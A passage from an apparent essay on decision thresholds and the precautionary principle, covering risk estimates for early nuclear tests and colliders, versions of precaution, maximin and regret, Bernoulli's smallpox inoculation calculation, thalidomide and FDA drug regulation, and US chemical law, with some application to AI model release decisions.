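Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but it also applies to the bomb. If Konopinski's analysis had a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of ignition given such a flaw had to be below 0.3 percent to meet Compton's limit. Bethe replied that probabilities made no sense here because no plausible explosion could create the conditions for ignition, but that is true only if the analysis was right.

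A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Los Alamos itself made a grave mistake with the bomb for its 1954 Castle Bravo test. The designers overlooked the contribution of one type of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

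Still, most mistakes would not make a harmless test catastrophic. Even an error as large as the one at Castle Bravo need not matter if the calculation has a wide enough safety margin. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the least well-supported number in the argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be.

Their argument does show that we can't put a tiny reported risk straight into the threshold formula. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below one in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster at the Geneva accelerator, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

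The best remedy is to find several independent arguments, so that a disaster is possible only if all of them fail. In the black-hole case, physicists argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they probably could not lose their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. As with the two tests in the worked example, having several arguments helps only to the extent that they do not share a mistake.

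### Unknown probabilities and enormous losses

Konopinski had well-established physics to work with. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people will misuse an AI model, so a critic can object that any value of *p* is a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers by comparing AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgments when they can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also one of the options.

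This answer is partly right, because a rough range is sometimes enough. Suppose experts put the chance of danger anywhere between 0.5 and 20 percent. A company with a ratio of 1,000 should withhold the model, since even the lowest estimate is above its threshold of 0.1 percent. But at a ratio of 10, the threshold of 9.1 percent falls within the range. The company could average the estimates, but this would hide the disagreement without settling it. It needs a default for such cases, or a rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as maximin, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

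Very large losses cause a different problem. If *H* includes all future generations, the threshold may be so close to zero that the formula rules out almost anything for which someone can imagine a disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for the pencil, but it fails when someone can describe a specific and far-fetched way for a technology to cause a disaster.

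*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those claims are reasonable, AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging. But withholding a technology can also lead to enormous losses. If a model might help someone start a pandemic or help doctors stop one, *H* and *B* are both huge, and small changes in our assumptions could change the ratio greatly in either direction.

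Ignoring the size of the loss would be just as bad a mistake. Kent describes physicists who wrote that, "beyond reasonable doubt", experiments at an American particle collider would not endanger the planet. Their main evidence was an upper limit of two in 100 million on the probability of a catastrophe. With six billion people alive, that limit still allowed an expected loss of up to 120 lives. The real risk may have been far smaller, since the figure was only an upper limit. But Kent calculates that, to match existing policy on radiation, the limit should have been about one in 10^15 per year, even without counting future generations.

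### When some people gain and others lose

The formula includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company may count only its own. Suppose that wrongful release is 100 times as bad for society as wrongful withholding. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm but receive all of the benefit, wrongful release is only 10 times as bad for the company. It will release a model that has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, although the threshold for society is below 1 percent.

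In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, too, private firms adopt the new technology too early when they ignore part of the damage. The most dangerous industries may adopt it first. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on each use equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores. If the government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it could bar the most dangerous ones from using the technology until experience has shown it to be relatively safe.

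A tax can make a company take account of other people's losses, but it doesn't make those people better off. Even when the total benefits exceed the total harms, millions of users may gain a little convenience while a few bystanders die. The bystanders never agreed to the risk, and nobody can compensate them afterwards. Some people would accept this if the benefits were large enough, as we do with traffic. Others think strangers have a right not to bear such risks, so no value of *B* would be enough.

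Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, takes a position between these views in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He thinks that even a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. He would let a developer impose a significant risk on other people only if the benefits exceeded the costs by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, and people without a conflict of interest had reviewed the case. In the worked example, with a ratio of 100, a tenfold margin would lower the threshold from 0.99 percent to about 0.1 percent, so two independent passes would no longer be enough.

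Kent also recommends agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. This is sensible advice for AI developers too, because a company that chooses its ratio after seeing the test results can justify almost any release.

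## The precautionary principle, and danger on both sides

The threshold formula needs a probability of danger, and for many new technologies nobody has a good estimate. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases, which allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. People often sum it up as "better safe than sorry". Asbestos is a standard example of failing to take precautions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

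Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, traces the precautionary principle to environmental initiatives of the 1970s and to German environmental policy in the 1980s. It later became a general principle of European law but remained controversial in the United States. Part of the controversy arises because people use the same name for rules with very different requirements.

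### Three versions

Most governments have accepted the version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. It can still decline to act for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor.

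The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial because everyone already agrees that we needn't wait for absolute proof, but the history of asbestos suggests otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that even a weak version restricts how officials may decide. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so a government that refuses to act until it can complete such an analysis is using uncertainty as a reason for inaction, which the weak version forbids.

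The second version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. It came out of a meeting at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, in January 1998, according to SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some causes and effects. The harm need not be serious, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision must also be open and democratic, and must consider every alternative, "including no action".

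The statement doesn't set a standard of proof. The proponent has to prove safety only up to some threshold. Critics often assume that the proof must be certain, which would stop almost everything, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. *The Idea of Precaution* (Rippe and Willemsen, 2018) suggests a strict threshold for new biotechnologies, under which people whose actions raise the fear of serious environmental damage must show that the damage is "extremely improbable or scientifically absurd".

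The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went further still in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He thought that the effects of modern technology reach further into the future than anyone can predict. His rule, quoted in Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014), was to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He based it on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the "existence or the essence of man as a whole".

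This threat is much graver than those in the other two versions, but Jonas requires much less evidence of it. According to Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for Jonas to impose an absolute duty. Jonas also thought the uncertainty would never go away, whereas supporters of the ordinary precautionary principle treat their measures as provisional and expect to adjust them as scientists learn more.

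| Version | Threat | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of doubt |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | Take precautions; the proponent must prove safety |
| Jonas | The end of humanity, or of what makes us human | A bare possibility | Do not take the gamble |

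The company with the Monday model could obey the Rio version by releasing it with a few cheap safeguards. Wingspread would require the company to prove that the model is safe enough. Jonas's rule would probably not apply, because a model that can break into one well-defended network does not threaten humanity's existence. It would apply if someone gave a credible account of how the model could cause human extinction, and might apply even if the account were not very credible.

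### Two problems with giving doom priority

Jonas's rule is attractive when the worst case is extinction and the best case is a slightly more convenient life. But sometimes there are prophecies of doom on both sides. Suppose some scientists warn that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could ruin the world's harvests, and others warn that global warming will ruin them unless somebody sprays. If both groups think the survival of humanity is at stake, Jonas's rule gives priority to both warnings and so does not help us choose.

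The rule also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books), and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out well. This is fair to the alarmists, but nobody may ever find out whether the ban was needed, as with a withheld drug.

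Some people apply Jonas's idea to beliefs instead of actions and give more weight to evidence of danger than to equally good evidence of safety. The ethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that this would distort our picture of the world. Others answer that regulators, unlike ordinary scientists, are mainly trying to prevent harm and can use different standards of evidence.

I think Harris and Holm are right, at least for anyone who also sets a threshold for withholding based on how bad each kind of error would be. If wrongful release is 100 times as bad as wrongful withholding, the threshold is a 0.99 percent chance of danger. An adviser whose honest estimate is 0.6 percent should recommend release. If she doubles her estimate to 1.2 percent out of caution, she will recommend withholding, but she will have counted the harm twice, because the threshold was already low to account for it.

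### The paralysis objection

Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation "whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He objects that regulation carries such risks too, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating.

A gene drive, for example, is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a whole wild population. Rippe and Willemsen mention that scientists could use one to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. Releasing it might damage an ecosystem, and withholding it leaves people exposed to malaria. Someone who forbids every possible risk of serious harm would therefore have to forbid both releasing the gene drive and withholding it.

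The philosopher Neil Manson made a related argument in 2002 against acting on the bare possibility of a catastrophe. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a precaution, an opponent can always invent a story in which the precaution itself ends in catastrophe, perhaps by ruining the economy and leading to a war. This is a serious problem for Jonas, who requires so little evidence.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. He argues that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that past cases suggest the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. His first point is correct about Rio, but the Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm, so Sunstein's description is fairly accurate. The second point depends partly on a well-known collection of cases in which people ignored early warnings. Such a collection will contain many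 cases where inaction was the worse mistake, but it can't show how often warnings were false or how much harm needless bans did.

Another reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good. On this view, a government that released the gene drive would be responsible for the damaged ecosystem, but one that withheld it would not be responsible for the malaria spread by mosquitoes. This reply is weaker when the government forbids someone else from using the remedy, because it is then doing more than failing to help, just as it would be if it stopped a doctor from treating a patient.

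Stirling thinks precaution, properly understood, applies equally to every option, including doing nothing. Officials should compare all the options and look for better ones, to steer innovation rather than block it. For the mosquitoes, they might consider bed nets, a vaccine, a trial in a large cage, or a gene drive that dies out after a few generations. This is the most useful reply, because people often present release and a ban as the only options when there are others. It doesn't help when every possible option is dangerous.

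Steel's reply works even then. He starts from the weak principle that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To turn it into advice, we have to specify a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, and adjust them to one another under two conditions:

- Consistency: if a version of the principle recommends a precaution, the same version must not also recommend against it.
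- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first condition, choose the least costly.

Steel suggests choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Sunstein's strong version of the principle gives inconsistent advice, so nobody should use it. This solves the logical problem, but we still have to choose the safety target, and in a hard case that choice can determine the decision.

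### The best worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is another way to make the principle precise. To use it, we only have to rank the outcomes.

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second option is 99 percent certain to bring 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore recommends it only under four conditions:

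1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The second and third conditions assume that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. Gardiner thinks his version fits ordinary decisions such as buying insurance, and that it explains what people argue about in climate policy. Few of them would reject precaution if all four conditions held, but they disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

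Gardiner's conditions answer Manson's objection because they exclude far-fetched scenarios. They also avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes, but only by limiting the rule to cases with a safe option. If every option could end in disaster, none guarantees an acceptable minimum, and Gardiner's version of the principle does not apply.

People who agree to be cautious without using probabilities may still disagree about how. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions: the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die whatever anyone does. If the lake's death counts as −12 and harm to the animals as −5, the results are as follows:

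| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. A rival rule, minimax regret, is to minimize how much worse our choice could turn out than the best one available in the same situation. Adding the chemical can be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing can be 7 worse than adding it, so adding it is better under this rule. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. I find their argument more convincing for decisions about technology, since maximin leaves out the good we give up.

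### Is the principle incoherent?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher of decision theory, claimed in 2006 to have proved that no serious version of the precautionary principle is consistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Under his version, roughly, we should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal. This conflicts with the idea that a large enough increase in the chance of something good can justify a very small increase in a fatal risk.

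Consider two treatments for a painful but harmless skin disease. The first kills one patient in a million and cures 10 percent. The second kills two in a million and cures 90 percent. A rule of always minimizing the chance of death would require the first, but most patients would sensibly choose the second, just as people accept similar risks whenever they drive to a restaurant.

Randall answers that Peterson has tested the principle in the wrong conditions. Peterson's proof assumes that we can list all the possible outcomes, rank them, and say which are more likely. Randall argues that someone who knows that much can use ordinary risk management, and that the precautionary principle is for people who know less. This is a reasonable answer for Gardiner's version, which is limited to cases where people know less. It seems less satisfactory for a principle that regulators are supposed to keep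 using as they learn more, because they may eventually know enough for Peterson's proof to apply.

Another possible answer is to deny that a large enough gain can always compensate for a fatal risk. Jonas would deny this where the survival of humanity is at stake, and the economist Jonathan Aldred argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain outweighs them. But if the death of one patient is such an outcome, nobody may drive to a restaurant either, because driving carries a small risk of killing someone. The answer is plausible only for the very worst outcomes, and even then it has to exclude those below some level of probability.

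I think the best answer is to give up the strict priority for avoiding death. A regulator who follows Steel can require stronger precautions against threats that are more serious and better supported by evidence, and still accept the second skin treatment. Peterson would probably say that this principle is too vague to test. He thinks a principle must give a precise instruction for every set of facts, but we don't demand this of other legal principles, such as the principle that punishments should be proportionate.

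### Smallpox inoculation in France

Before vaccination, doctors could protect people from smallpox by inoculation. They put matter from a patient's sores into a small cut in a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild case and then lifelong immunity. But inoculation killed some people, and a newly inoculated person could give others the full disease. People who refused it were very likely to catch smallpox if they lived long enough.

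In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli presented a calculation to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He assumed that anyone who had not yet had smallpox had a one-in-eight chance of catching it each year, and that it killed one in eight of the people who caught it. It follows that, among people alive at age *a*, the share who have not had smallpox is

8/(1 + 7*e*^(*a*/8)),

which is about 31 percent at age 10 and 6 percent at age 24. Bernoulli combined this with a table of how many people survived to each age, and worked out how many more would survive if smallpox disappeared. The average length of life would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

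He put the risk of dying from inoculation at about one in 200. If doctors inoculated every newborn and one in 200 died at once, the average life would still be about 29 years and 7 months. Deaths from the operation would shorten the average life by less than two months, while the protection would add more than three years.

Another mathematician, Jean le Rond d'Alembert, criticized the calculation at the Academy later that year. He supported inoculation but thought Bernoulli had argued for it badly. Nobody had good enough records to say that the chance of catching smallpox, or of dying from it, was the same at every age. D'Alembert also denied that average lifespan was the right measure. The operation might kill someone within weeks, whereas the extra years would mostly come much later, when people might enjoy them less. A mother deciding about her child might refuse this exchange even if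 a state that cares only about the total years lived might accept it.

Bernoulli's own figures show that d'Alembert had a point. If only average length of life matters, inoculating all newborns is worthwhile as long as it kills fewer than about 10.6 percent of them. Few parents would agree to an operation that killed one child in ten so that the others could live about three years longer on average.

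If inoculation kills one person in 200, though, d'Alembert's objection is mostly about how far ahead to look. On Bernoulli's assumptions, someone who has never had smallpox has a one-in-64 chance of dying from it in the next year, or about one in 770 in the next month. Refusing inoculation is therefore safer for the coming month. After about four months, the person who refused has run as large a risk as the person who accepted, and may still catch smallpox.

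In June 1763, during an epidemic that some people blamed on inoculation, the Parlement of Paris banned the practice in towns and their suburbs. The Parlement, a high court with some powers of government, asked the university's faculties of medicine and theology whether to permit, forbid or tolerate inoculation, and the ban was to last until they answered. The medical faculty chose twelve doctors to study the question, and they split six to six.

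The versions of the precautionary principle do little better than the doctors. Under the Rio rule, if it is extended from the environment to health, doubt is no reason to postpone measures against a serious threat. But smallpox and inoculation were both serious threats, so the rule doesn't settle which one to act against. Under Wingspread, inoculators would have to prove their operation safe. If they had to show that death was extremely improbable, a risk of one in 200 would be too high, and smallpox would go on killing far more people than inoculation. Jonas's rule would not apply, since neither danger threatened the survival of humanity.

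Maximin gives no clear answer either, because the worst outcome is death whether one accepts the operation or refuses it. If we count an earlier death as worse, maximin favors refusal, no matter how deadly smallpox is or how safe the operation becomes. Gardiner's conditions rightly rule out using maximin here, because refusal does not guarantee an acceptable outcome.

The answer Steel's method gives depends on the safety target. Suppose no policy may expose a person to more than a one-in-1,000 chance of death over the next year. Inoculation exceeds that limit, so this version of the principle recommends a ban. But a ban exceeds it too, because it leaves people with a one-in-64 chance of dying from smallpox, so this version is inconsistent and we have to discard it. If the limit is one in 100, inoculation passes and a ban fails, so the principle recommends inoculation.

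But suppose officials choose a limit of one in 500 over the next month. Inoculation fails and a ban passes, so officials following this version would consistently choose a ban, this month and every month after. Yet over a year, smallpox would kill about three times as many of these people as the operation would have. A consistent rule can still lead to this mistake, so officials also have to look far enough ahead to count most of the harm on both sides.

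A better argument for the Parlement's caution is that a patient who chose inoculation might infect neighbors who had not accepted the risk, and Bernoulli's calculation left them out. It was reasonable to make inoculators show that they could keep their patients away from other people. The ban in towns was also a middle course, a form of restricted access, because doctors could still inoculate in the countryside. But it gave little help to poor families who could not afford to leave.

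### Permission as the default

Opponents of precaution often start from the opposite default, that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. The American policy writer Adam Thierer calls this "permissionless innovation." The innovation principle, which a group of chief executives urged on the European Union in 2013, is more modest. Under it, officials would consider the effect on innovation whenever they plan a new rule. Like the Rio version of the precautionary principle, it would only stop them from ignoring one kind of loss.

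The best argument for permission comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in 1988 that we learn to make things safe mainly by trial and error. If people must prove a technology harmless before anyone may try it, they can't gather the experience needed to prove it. Requiring this proof also keeps older and possibly more dangerous technologies in use.

The history of inoculation supports him. English records from the 1720s suggested that the operation killed about one patient in 50, and by 1760 Bernoulli was using a figure of one in 200. Some of the difference may have come from choosing healthier patients, but doctors were also getting better at the operation. Inoculation also helped to produce vaccination, which was much safer. The English doctor Edward Jenner developed it in the 1790s after studying people who did not react to inoculation because they had already had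 cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. A country that had banned inoculation from the start would have had fewer chances to notice that cowpox protected people against smallpox.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from an American think tank, applies a similar view to large language models. It warns that the precautionary principle can stifle innovation and distort regulators' priorities, and it favors rules for particular uses over one general set. This approach makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because customers complain and the company or a regulator can fix the problem.

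Trial and error works less well when the errors are slow to appear. People used asbestos for decades before the extent of the lung disease was clear, so millions were exposed before anyone could learn from the error. Trial and error also works badly when nobody can undo the error, which is the economists' reason for delaying irreversible steps. A gene drive may keep spreading after scientists discover that it was a mistake. People also have to be able to survive the error, as with Gans's learning by doing.

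Wildavsky's argument therefore supports trials that are small enough to survive, reveal harm quickly, and can be stopped. Scientists could test the gene drive first in a cage, then on an island, before releasing it on a continent. But the mosquitoes may escape from the island, and even a successful trial there leaves some doubt about what they would do elsewhere.

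## Burdens of proof in licensing drugs, chemicals and reactors

Agencies that license drugs, chemicals and nuclear reactors regularly decide what a company must show before it may go ahead. Their rules differ in every element of a burden of doubt. Some governments also changed a rule after a disaster or a long run of failures, so we can compare results before and after the change.

| Regime | Default | Who must prove | What they must show | Who decides |
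|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | Sale, unless the agency objects in time | The maker | Some evidence of safety | FDA |
| US drugs since 1962 | No sale | The maker | Safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | FDA |
| US chemicals already on sale, 1976–2016 | Sale | The agency | An "unreasonable risk" | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | No sale without data | The maker or importer | Data on hazards and, for the most worrying chemicals, a case for each use | European Chemicals Agency and European Commission |
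| US reactors | No building or operation | The applicant | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded with a 1938 law requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that a company could start selling unless the FDA rejected its application within 60 days. So although the company had to provide evidence, its drug would go on sale if a busy official did nothing.

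In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the company had not tested the drug adequately. Each time her deadline approached, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which reset the deadline. She had noticed a British report of nerve damage in patients, but did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. In November 1961 a German doctor linked it to missing and shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew its American application the following March. By then thalidomide had injured thousands of babies worldwide.

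If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, the company would probably have been selling it in 1961. Instead, the company had to persuade her that it was safe, which allowed her to refuse. But she had to keep refusing, because otherwise the company could sell the drug by default.

Better testing might not have caught thalidomide's danger. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug and might have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought even the stricter 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Laboratories relied heavily on rats and mice, which are much less sensitive to it than rabbits or people. Kelsey's delay worked because Europeans were taking the drug in the meantime, and birth defects in their children revealed the danger.

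Some Americans were taking thalidomide too, because the burden of proof applied only to sales and the law left tests on people almost unsupervised. Seidman reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 women whom doctors reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the drug from these American supplies early in pregnancy.

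The drug amendments of 1962 closed this gap by requiring companies to get the FDA's permission before they tested a drug on people. They also removed the deadline, so the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval, and required well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked. One company submitted 27 pages for a new drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for another thirty years later. Even so, a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

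It made sense for a disaster about safety to lead to a rule about effectiveness, because nobody can say how much danger is acceptable without knowing what the drug does. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. He was nearly right, since the FDA approved it in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

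### Counting the drugs that never arrived

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 rules. Companies introduced about 41 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether this drop would have happened without the change in the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted that introductions would have stayed at about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

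The loss of 25 new drugs a year did harm only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman concluded that the law had prevented little waste. He reasoned that if doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, they would have bought fewer as they learned from experience, but new drugs from those years kept their share of the market over the next four years. As Seidman summarizes his figures, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because drug companies faced less competition. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10 percent tax on prescriptions.

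The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman's equation accounts for that earlier fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data, which is little basis for projecting the next eight. The FDA also claimed that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

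The most serious objection came from Senator Gaylord Nelson, who denied that sales show what a drug is worth. If doctors can't tell from a few patients whether a drug works, they may keep prescribing a useless one for years, and its steady sales won't show that it works. Peltzman partly answered this by comparing hospital purchases with everyone else's, since many hospitals had expert committees choose their drugs. A year after introduction, new drugs from just before the 1962 law had 5.6 percent of the hospital market and 14 percent of the rest. By the fourth year the figures were 11.8 and 13.6 percent, so the committees had come to choose the drugs that ordinary doctors were already buying.

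Another of his checks was less favorable to his conclusion. In evaluations by the American Medical Association, he found possible grounds for doubting the value of 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He thought the money wasted on the doubtful drugs was too small to change his conclusion. The law may still have made new drugs more reliable on average, even if patients lost a great deal because of it.

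Peltzman's 1973 paper also leaves out safety, so we can't use it to judge whether the law was worth having. In a larger study, which Seidman calls highly speculative, he did try to compare the cost of occasional disasters with the cost of delay. An FDA witness objected that he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. His objection is understandable, but it is just as hard to put a dollar value on patients who die waiting for a drug. The FDA also declared the benefits of regulation greater than the costs without measuring either.

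The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by comparing particular drugs. He found that Britain had gained more from having new drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the United States approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while Britain continued to get them. The law was only partly to blame. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block every new heart drug from 1968 to 1972. The FDA later removed some of the bottlenecks, and Wardell told the Senate in 1974 that it had improved markedly under the same law.

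When senators pressed Peltzman for examples of drugs that Americans were missing, he mentioned practolol, a heart drug available in Britain. Within a few years, British doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes and cause scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The case shows that an early comparison can make the faster country look better than it should, because some drugs' harms have not yet been discovered, though one example does not refute Wardell's comparison.

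A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That is good evidence for moving quickly in a pandemic, when every week of delay causes many deaths, but much weaker evidence about how quickly to approve another sedative.

### How much proof for a dying patient?

Drug trials usually must meet a standard that gives a useless drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) argue that this figure should depend on the disease. They compare the losses from approving a useless drug with those from rejecting an effective one, as in the threshold formula.

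They measure loss on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, and put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient. The loss from rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability among people who have it. They assume that half of the drugs tested work. They also count harm during the trial, when some patients may be taking a useless drug while others wait for a good one. They then choose the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total expected loss.

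| Disease | Severity | Best chance of letting a useless drug pass | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal significance thresholds of 23.9–27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

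The threshold formula implies that the doctor should accept a drug for pancreatic cancer unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91 percent. A drug that barely passes is therefore about 91 percent likely to be useless. Most drugs that pass will do so by a wide margin, however, and if half of those tested work, about 22 percent of the approved ones will be useless. A patient who expects to die within months and has no other treatment may accept this risk.

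But the calculation seems to exaggerate the loss from rejecting a good drug. It counts the whole severity of the disease, as though the drug would cure everyone, while the trial is designed to detect an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed a tenth of the harm, the loss from rejecting it would be about 0.07, the same as the harm from side effects. For a form of pneumonia with a severity of about 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate a figure of 4.5 percent, which is looser than 2.5 percent but much stricter than 28 percent.

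The FDA has programs that speed up approval for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that these programs change the statistical threshold. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. The first approach the guidance proposes for judging success is still to control how often ineffective drugs pass (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

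### Chemicals: who pays for not knowing

For 40 years, American law on most industrial chemicals worked nearly the opposite way. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 took effect, and companies could keep selling them unless the EPA showed an unreasonable risk. The agency usually needed tests to show this, but before it could order them, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that large numbers of people were exposed to it. A company that knew little about its product was therefore fairly safe from regulation and had a good reason not to find out more.

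The rule for new chemicals resembled the 1938 drug law. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how heavy its burden of proof was. The agency worked on the ban for ten years and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of it, mainly because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. The danger of asbestos was hardly in doubt by then. After that, the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the old law.

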